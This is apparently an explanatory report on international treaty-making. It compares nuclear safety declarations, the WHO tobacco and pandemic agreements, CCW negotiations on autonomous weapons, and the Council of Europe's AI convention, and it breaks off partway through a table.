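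The conference opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015, and the parties agreed the same day that they could not reach consensus on the amendment. They instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. The declaration applies the Swiss objective in full only to new plants. For existing plants, countries are to carry out regular safety assessments and make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time. The parties also agreed to report on these principles from their next review meeting, in 2017. A government that ignores the declaration does not violate a treaty, but it may have to explain its actions to the other parties.

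### Why one disaster produced treaties and another did not

A common explanation for how quickly states agreed on the 1986 conventions is that they already had a text to work from. Much of the Assistance Convention does come directly from the 1984 guidelines. But the IAEA also had dozens of safety codes and guides when Chernobyl happened, and the accident did not make any of them binding.

The burden of the duty seems to have mattered more. A country can notify others of an accident without changing how it runs its reactors, and it benefits when others do the same. Governments made notification voluntary where it threatened to become burdensome, as with nuclear weapons. Binding safety standards would have given outsiders a say over every reactor, even in countries whose officials believed their reactors had little in common with Chernobyl's Soviet design. That belief was harder to defend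 after the accident at Fukushima, whose reactors were an American design, but many governments still refused to accept a precise duty.

A new treaty also had less to add after Fukushima than after Chernobyl. The 1986 conventions already covered warning and assistance, which left mainly prevention, where governments had defended their national control for decades.

The European Union did make its rules stricter in July 2014, when it amended its nuclear safety directive to include an objective very close to the Swiss one. The EU objective applies in full to new plants and serves as a reference for improving older ones. EU members had already accepted a common directive in 2009. Under the Euratom treaty, a qualified majority of governments can adopt such a law without national ratification. Switzerland, by contrast, needed new consent from countries that had joined a convention without detailed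 standards.

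## Tobacco control and the pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can draft treaties under article 19 of its constitution, but for its first half-century it mostly gave advice. From 1970 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, passed more than a dozen non-binding resolutions urging governments to act against smoking. In 1996 the Assembly asked for a framework convention, and formal negotiations began in 2000. By then cigarette companies were expanding in poorer countries, and US lawsuits had made public thousands of internal company documents about the harm of smoking, but no single disaster had prompted the negotiations.

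Negotiators adopted the text of WHO's *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2003) on 1 March 2003, according to a note by WHO (2003). The World Health Assembly approved it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, after 40 ratifications. It now has 183 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, did not sign.

Governments put the tobacco convention into force before they worked out its guidelines and a protocol. They reversed this order for the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, which no country can sign until governments have settled its most disputed part.

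### How the tobacco guidelines work

Article 7 of the tobacco convention requires the conference of the parties to propose guidelines for articles 8 to 13, which cover subjects such as smoke-free places, packaging and advertising. The conference normally meets every two years. FCA's *Guidelines on Article 11* (2007), a briefing by a coalition of campaign groups, asked the second conference, in Bangkok, to start work on packaging at once so that the third could adopt the result. The parties agreed, and a working group of governments wrote a draft. The third conference, in Durban, adopted it by consensus in November 2008, about 16 months after Bangkok, and no parliament had to approve it. By 2013 the parties had adopted seven sets of guidelines, which are collected in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013).

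The parties had no quick way to make such details binding. Article 29 limits annexes to lists, forms and descriptive material on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. Even these follow the procedure for amendments, which requires two-thirds of the parties to accept a change.

The packaging rules show how far the guidelines go beyond the treaty.

| Subject | Article 11 of the convention | Guidelines (2008) |
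|---|---|---|
| Size of health warnings | At least 30% of the main faces of the pack; "should" be 50% or more | More than 50%, and as much as possible |
| Pictures in warnings | Allowed | Recommended |
| Misleading packaging | Not allowed; terms such as "light" and "mild" may count as misleading | Ban such terms, and also figures for tar and nicotine |
| Logos and brand colours | Not mentioned | Consider banning them ("plain packaging") |

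A country that prints warnings on 35% of the pack therefore complies with the treaty's minimum but falls well short of the guidelines. *Guidelines Article 11* also recommends that governments "aim to implement the most effective measures they can achieve", which lets each government decide what it can achieve.

The gap is wider for article 5.3, a single sentence that obliges parties to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests "in accordance with national law". Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guidelines urge officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary for regulation, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with it. A health minister who dines privately with cigarette company representatives clearly departs from this advice, but it is much less clear whether the minister also breaches the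 treaty.

### How the guidelines helped Uruguay and Australia

Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single version in 2008, so that a company could not sell a red pack and a gold pack under the same name and imply that one was less harmful. The next year it required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack, up from 50%. Philip Morris brought a claim in 2010 under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, asking for about $22 million. The company argued that the rules had destroyed the value of its brands and that Uruguay had adopted them without studying whether they would work.

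In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. They accepted that a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence that governments had gathered under the tobacco convention, without repeating the research itself. All three arbitrators upheld the larger warnings, which the guidelines recommended. One of them, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule and pointed out that neither the convention nor the guidelines called for it. The other two thought the rule was a reasonable way to stop misleading packaging. Uruguay's case was therefore stronger where it had followed a specific guideline.

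In December 2012, Australia became the first country to require plain packaging. Tobacco in Australia's *WHO FCTC in an Australian context* notes that the guidelines on both packaging and advertising recommend plain packs. Australia's argument from these guidelines mattered most at the World Trade Organization, where Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained that the law restricted trade and the use of trademarks. Philip Morris also brought an investment claim, which failed because the company had restructured itself to gain the right to sue.

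A trade panel ruled for Australia in 2018. It refused to treat the guidelines as an international standard for plain packaging, a status that would have created a presumption in Australia's favour, but it cited them as evidence that Australia was acting in line with emerging international health policy. The Appellate Body upheld the ruling in June 2020 and described the panel's use of the guidelines as additional factual support. The complaining countries still had the burden of proof, and they lost because they could not show that plain packaging was incapable of reducing smoking, or that a measure that restricted trade less would work as well.

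Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Essential Elements of Packaging and Labelling* (2011) argues that the guidelines are a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting the treaty to take into account. The International Court of Justice later reasoned in a similar way about the climate conferences' 1.5°C decisions. But under paragraph 46 of the packaging guidelines, parties "should consider" plain packaging, as the same group's *Plain Packaging and the WHO FCTC* shows. Even if a court accepted the argument, those words would be hard to read as a duty to adopt it.

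In both disputes, the guidelines protected governments that wanted to act but did not compel others to do so. That protection was still valuable. New Zealand had delayed its own plain-packaging law while it watched the cases against Australia, and more than 20 countries have now adopted such laws.

### The protocol on illicit trade

Smugglers sell cigarettes without tax, which makes them cheaper and weakens tobacco taxation, one of the most effective measures against smoking. Article 15 of the tobacco convention requires parties to have packets marked to help determine their origin, but does not describe a common system.

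In July 2007 the Bangkok conference set up a body to negotiate a protocol. Talks began in 2008, and the parties adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in Seoul on 12 November 2012. It requires them to license manufacturers and to put a unique code on every packet, linked to records of where and when a factory made the packet and where the company meant to sell it. If customs officers in Nigeria seize a lorryload of cigarettes, for example, they can ask which factory produced them and at what point they left the legal supply chain.

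The protocol needed 40 ratifications, as the convention had, but took almost six years to get them instead of less than two. It entered into force on 25 September 2018, more than 15 years after governments had adopted article 15. About 70 of the convention's 183 parties have joined the protocol. China, the largest cigarette producer, signed it in 2013 but hasn't ratified it. Licensing and tracking systems are costly to run, and a country can stay out without losing any of its rights under the convention.

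Article 13 of the convention also required the parties to consider a protocol on cross-border advertising. They never negotiated one. Instead, they covered the subject in the 2008 guidelines on advertising and added more specific guidelines in 2024.

### Did the convention reduce smoking?

WHO estimates that the share of adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in 2024. Smoking was already declining in many countries before the convention, so the question is whether the convention sped up the decline.

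Steven Hoffman and colleagues published two studies of the tobacco convention's effect on cigarette consumption in the *BMJ* in 2019. In the first they collected consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarettes. In the second they tested whether the trend changed after the convention's adoption in 2003. They compared the slope before and after adoption, and they also used the earlier data to forecast what consumption would have been without the convention. Neither method showed a significant change in the rate at which global consumption per adult was falling. The result was the same when they counted from the start of work on the treaty in 1999, or from the year it became binding in each country.

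The global figure combines very different results. After 2003, annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the forecast in high-income countries, but more than 500 above it in low- and middle-income countries. Tobacco companies may have put more effort into poorer countries as richer ones tightened their laws, but the study could not establish this.

Critics objected that a treaty's date is a poor measure of what governments did under it. Many countries ratified and then introduced few of the policies. The convention also gave each party three years after joining to put warnings on packs and five to restrict advertising, so a real effect might appear too gradually for a test that looks for a break in the trend. China's rising consumption could hide progress elsewhere in any world total. People there smoked about 2.5 million tonnes of cigarettes in 2013, roughly seven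 times as much as in Russia, the next-largest consumer.

In a 2017 study of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues counted how many of five main tobacco control measures, such as high taxes and smoke-free laws, each country had newly brought up to the highest standard between 2007 and 2014. Each additional measure was associated with a fall in the smoking rate of about 1.6 percentage points between 2005 and 2015. This is good evidence that the measures work, but not that the treaty does, because some governments would have adopted them without it.

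Guillermo Paraje and colleagues came closer to testing the treaty itself in a 2024 study of 171 countries, which made use of differences in when countries ratified. They estimated that ratification reduced smoking, particularly among young people. Countries may have ratified when they were ready to act, though, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. Hoffman and colleagues wanted governments to carry out more tobacco policies, and did not conclude that such policies fail. The convention probably helped governments that were willing to regulate, as it did in the packaging cases, but nobody has shown that it sped up the decline in smoking worldwide.

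### A treaty that cannot open for signature

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and eleven abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia, Israel and Iran. Third World Network (2025) reports that some abstained because they had not finished their domestic procedures or because a crucial annex did not yet exist.

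That annex is to set up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous new viruses and other pathogens, along with their genetic sequences. In return, they would get a share of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop. Under article 12 of WHO's *Pandemic Agreement* (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give WHO rapid access to a targeted 20% of what it produces in a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least half of this and sell WHO the rest at affordable prices. If a manufacturer made 100 million doses a month, WHO could expect about 20 million, of which at least 10 million would be free. WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

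Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force. (*KBIA's There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.' (2026)* explains the dispute well, but the agreement has not been signed, despite the headline.) Until it is in force, the agreement amounts to non-binding advice, and the resolution that adopted it (WHO, 2025) urges states to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic breaks out.

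### Who wants what from the annex

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work almost immediately. Richer countries and the pharmaceutical industry want to preserve this speed through databases that researchers anywhere can easily use.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine doses to cover their populations several times over, while many poorer countries waited. Governments in the global south therefore want guaranteed access to vaccines before they share pathogen samples or genetic sequences, because they have little left to bargain with once a sequence is freely available.

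The pandemic agreement has a precedent in influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments responded in 2011 by adopting WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework is non-binding, but vaccine makers sign binding contracts with WHO under it.

Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals for the new system. Under the African countries' "federated" model, states would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both proposals include binding contracts, tracking numbers for samples and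 a laboratory network coordinated by WHO.

The main disagreement is over when the obligations should begin. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that a university laboratory studying how a virus enters cells should not face the same terms as a company about to sell a vaccine. They argued that heavy conditions would slow research and encourage people to avoid the system.

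James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise in which scientists and companies could use the data freely, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the Third World Network, objects that a company approached years later "can just say no". Her objection would be strongest if only poor countries made the contract a condition of sale, since a company could do without those markets in a pandemic. It would be much weaker if the European Union also required the contract.

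### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Negotiators missed their deadline to finish the annex for the May 2026 Assembly, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. It also allowed for an earlier special session, which Buder says negotiators thought unlikely.

Accounts of the eighth round of talks, held in September, differ. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told NPR (in a report republished by KBIA) that the mood was sombre and the agreement in "continued limbo". *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's negotiator warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement. But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were calm and converging, and that some saw no reason to hurry. Its publisher, the Third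 World Network, supports the developing countries' position. Negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

The ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that the Brazilian co-chair of the talks claimed significant progress on both access and benefits. Three more sessions are planned for January, February and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target for finishing is still the Assembly in May 2027.

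The United States has left WHO and takes no part in the talks. It is making its own agreements with individual countries, some of which will provide pathogen data in return for health aid. Moon compares these agreements to termites in the wood of a house still being built. If enough countries promise their data to the United States, access to the shared system will be worth less to companies, and WHO will find it harder to demand vaccines in return.

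### Optional protocol or condition of the treaty

Article 29 of the Pandemic Agreement allows protocols, so the drafters could have left the exchange to an optional one, as governments did with smuggling under the tobacco convention. The agreement might then already be in force, including its duties to draw up plans for detecting outbreaks and to strengthen national regulators.

Postponing the protocol on smuggling was relatively harmless because no country had accepted the tobacco convention in return for it. Health warnings in Brazil are just as useful whether or not China tracks its cigarettes. In the pandemic talks, however, countries would share pathogen samples in return for vaccines. If the vaccine rules had been in an optional protocol, countries with large drug companies could have joined the main agreement, benefited from other countries' monitoring of outbreaks and stayed out of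 the protocol. Poorer countries therefore had good reason to insist on a single package, and article 12 requires all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time.

Because of this choice, a dispute over one article holds up all 35. Any group that cares more about the annex than about the rest of the agreement can also use delay as a bargaining tool. The World Health Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so no single country has a formal veto, but outvoting the countries that produce most vaccines would achieve little if they then refused to ratify.

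Delaying the treaty does not ensure that countries with vaccine industries will join. Any 60 states can bring the Pandemic Agreement into force, even if none of them has a vaccine industry, whereas the Montreal Protocol required ratification by states that used most of the chemicals it controlled. Contracts could partly make up for a vaccine-producing country's absence, since a company might sign one with WHO even if its government did not join. But that government could still restrict vaccine exports, as India did in 2021 during its own wave of COVID-19.

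## Autonomous weapons and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty on weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Its members, unlike those of the World Health Assembly, can adopt new rules only if no government objects. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an international text about these weapons, but did not decide whether it should be binding.

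### A convention with few rules of its own

Governments concluded the convention in Geneva in October 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The main text covers when the convention applies, how states join and leave, and how they can add rules. All the bans and limits on weapons are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of these when it joins. The United States, for example, joined in 1995 with two protocols and did not accept the one on incendiary weapons until 2009.

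The convention has five protocols (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). The original three cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Members added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. A protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it.

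The main obstacle to a new protocol is adopting the text, which any of the 128 parties can block. Once adopted, the protocol needs only twenty states to consent to be bound before it can enter into force. Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that limits on weapons achieve little unless the states with the largest armies accept them.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued for a ban since the 1980s. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled a rifle-mounted laser a few weeks later. In October the convention's parties adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of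 such weapons, before any army had used them widely.

The ban on blinding lasers covers only those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser range-finders and could still develop lasers that dazzle temporarily. The strongest military power had also just given up blinding lasers, so the consensus rule was only a small obstacle for the ban's supporters.

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, which were killing or maiming many thousands of civilians a year. When it resumed in May 1996, the parties tightened the mine protocol but did not ban anti-personnel mines. They required these mines to be detectable, and they required most of those laid outside fenced and guarded areas to self-destruct after a time. Governments could take up to nine years to meet these standards.

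In October 1996, Canada invited the governments that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, and the United States failed to win an exception for its mines in Korea. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

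Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. It began talks outside the CCW in February 2007. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December.

Supporters of strict rules have also used the CCW's consensus rule to block an agreement. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of the Oslo treaty, which bans cluster munitions, and negotiated a weaker protocol inside the CCW. The draft of November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met certain technical standards, with up to 12 years to comply. The American government said the protocol would cover more than two million of its munitions. About 50 states, most of them members of the Oslo treaty, rejected the draft because it would have given legal approval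 to weapons they had just banned.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the forum has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is correct only if one excludes the 2003 protocol, which mainly concerns clearing up after a war.

### Eleven principles

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, warned the Human Rights Council about weapons that could choose their own targets. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that Heyns's report led to the discussion in the CCW. The convention's parties held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

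In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, and the parties endorsed them that November. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles concern legal reviews of new weapons, the risk of terrorists obtaining them, and the need not to hamper peaceful technology. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any system.

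At the 2021 review conference, many states wanted to negotiate a protocol, but Russia, the United States and India were among those that did not, and the group of governmental experts continued its discussions. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore discuss the wording of a treaty without formally agreeing to negotiate one.

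Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly then called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A year later 76 states favoured negotiating, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

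### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, shows the two-part approach that most delegations supported. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The first part prohibits systems that cannot be used lawfully. These include weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any system whose users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. States should not make or stockpile systems that could never comply with humanitarian law.

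The second part regulates all other autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of targets a system can attack on its own, as well as the area, duration and number of attacks. They should make sure the system can be switched off in time and cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. They should also test it under realistic conditions, train its operators and investigate incidents.

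Most of the prohibitions apply existing law to a new kind of weapon. An indiscriminate weapon, for example, is already illegal whether or not it is autonomous. If governments turned this text into a protocol word for word, much of its binding part would repeat what the law already requires. Many of the measures that would add something, such as the limits on area and duration, would remain advice because they use the word "should".

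ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Like the laser protocol, this would prohibit weapons by their purpose, so governments would not first have to judge whether a particular system could comply with humanitarian law. The United States gave up blinding lasers before they were banned, but no major military power has done the same with these autonomous weapons.

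### What changed on the last day

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a session that ran past midnight. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day and removed a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets before an attack. Each country brought about ten legal experts, about double the number in many other delegations.

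The adopted text differs from the December draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one weapon system | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law |
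| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard" for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References to these stages removed |

Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that delegates had complained before the final session that some of this language was missing from the December draft, so it had apparently been restored and then removed again.

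The new definition may cover more than its drafters intended, although the chair told delegations that it meant the same as the old one. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording it might be, and a government might then have to review the station's legality as it would a weapon's.

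The experts also had to decide when a person has chosen the target. The chair explained the distinction on the last day, according to a transcript the United Nations produced with speech recognition. A particular formation of tanks that officers have identified is a "specific group of targets". If officers tell the system to attack tanks in general and it selects which ones, the system counts as autonomous.

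### The dispute over human control

Suppose an officer sends drones to destroy radar stations anywhere within a ten-kilometre square during the next half hour. She has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but the drones select which radars to hit. Delegations disagreed about whether this gives her enough control.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, before a weapon system selects a target. By September 2026 the answer was largely yes. Italy's delegate said the agreed text covers control "exercised directly or indirectly". Turkey put on record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia went further, saying each state should decide how to exercise control.

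Campaigners want "meaningful human control", by which they generally mean that an operator understands the likely effects of an attack and can still intervene. But all of these governments could sign a protocol requiring "control and human judgment" without changing how they use their weapons. The word "context-appropriate" had the same weakness, so removing it may matter less than dropping the specific requirement for people to review targets.

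Statements made a few days later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show that governments understood the same text differently. Austria complained that a few delegations had made "fundamental changes" at the last minute, but wanted to use the result to negotiate a protocol. France listed missing subjects, including reviews of modified systems. The United States agreed that these reviews needed more work and asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year. India also wanted more time. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine it with non-binding parts.

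### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a protocol and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

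Russia held up the first day by refusing to accept the agenda. It demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks, while the Americans sought a text that everyone could accept.

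The compromise came before dawn on Saturday 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

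The new task goes slightly further than the old one. The experts had worked on elements of an instrument since 2023, and they are now supposed to write the instrument itself. But they need consensus on both its content and any recommendation about its legal form. A government that doesn't want binding rules can therefore help write the text, accept it as guidelines and block its adoption as a protocol.

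The exact number of states that want binding rules is hard to establish because the published figures measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The ICRC cites the 163 states that supported a General Assembly committee's resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a state could support that resolution without promising to accept a treaty.

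Reports also differ on France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both among the opponents of a binding law, while IBTimes UK includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France had said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus, which may be why reporters placed it on both sides.

### Leave the forum or stay?

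The case for leaving the CCW is that earlier treaties negotiated outside it were quicker to agree and stricter. Governments agreed the text of the mine treaty about 11 months after Axworthy's invitation, and the text of the cluster munitions treaty about 15 months after the first meeting on it. The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than 12 years without starting formal treaty negotiations. Both outside treaties banned weapons that the CCW's members had only been willing to restrict.

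Many governments want to keep the talks in the CCW because the main military powers are parties to it. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, so this argument is more than an excuse for delay. Russia also calls the CCW the best possible forum, but it has an obvious interest in keeping the talks where it can veto any result.

The mine treaty gives some support to both sides. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. For years even some non-members used few mines. But the United States had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty does not fully explain American restraint. In late 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

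Russia never joined the mine treaty and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon Russia would use against them. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

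The cluster munitions treaty has had similar results. By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 1.5 million munitions. But Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined, both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

These withdrawals show that a treaty is weak when a likely enemy has not joined it, but not that staying in the CCW would have protected civilians better. Russia has accepted the amended mine protocol, but Ukrainian officials have reported Russian booby traps on dead bodies, which that protocol forbids. The five countries that left the Ottawa treaty still belong to the protocol, so its weaker rules remain as a minimum. Countries could make a stricter treaty elsewhere without giving up the older one.

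Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban than mines by either route. Many armies could do without mines, but several now consider autonomy essential to future wars, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Compliance would probably be harder to check too, because a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, while inspectors can count mines in a warehouse. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China might still discourage exports and make the weapons less acceptable, but its members would face the argument the Baltic states made about mines, perhaps sooner than the mine treaty's members did.

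Supporters of binding rules could also use article 8 of the CCW, as Panama suggested. It allows a majority of the parties to call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough. But under the article, the conference must adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so opponents could still claim a veto.

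The other option is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia and the United States are still not parties.

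## The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI

While the CCW's members argued about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, another group of governments completed the first binding treaty on AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention was still not in force in late October 2026.

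### Why the rules stayed general

In 2019 the Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee surveyed existing guidelines, concluded that a binding text would usefully complement them, and described its possible elements in December 2021. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

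The European Union and eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations. Drawing partly on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) finds in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should bind private companies. The Commission wanted its duties to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had passed no general law on AI that would let the government promise more. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which largely prevailed. The Commission could accept this because the EU's own AI Act was going to regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty required.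 Many EU governments also preferred a weaker text that more countries would join.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments using AI for repression could not join without accepting limits. EU members had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they did not give the Commission a mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually accepted an exemption.

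Campaign groups and companies could comment on drafts but were not part of the group that wrote them. Campaigners helped secure the article on risk assessment. Companies said little, because they realised early that the treaty would not regulate them directly.

In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) gives a more technical reason for the general wording. It says the drafters wanted principles that could apply flexibly in "rapidly changing contexts". That is a good reason to leave out technical standards, but it doesn't explain why each state may decide how far to cover companies.

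### What the treaty requires

The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding recommendation, as revised in November 2023. Its principles, such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, also resemble those in earlier guidelines. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) uses firm verbs but leaves states much discretion. For most of the principles, a state must "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can comply by keeping laws it already has.

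| Subject | What a party must do | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities and their contractors (article 3) | Apply the convention | Whether its existing laws are enough |
| Other companies (article 3) | Address the risks they create | Whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" |
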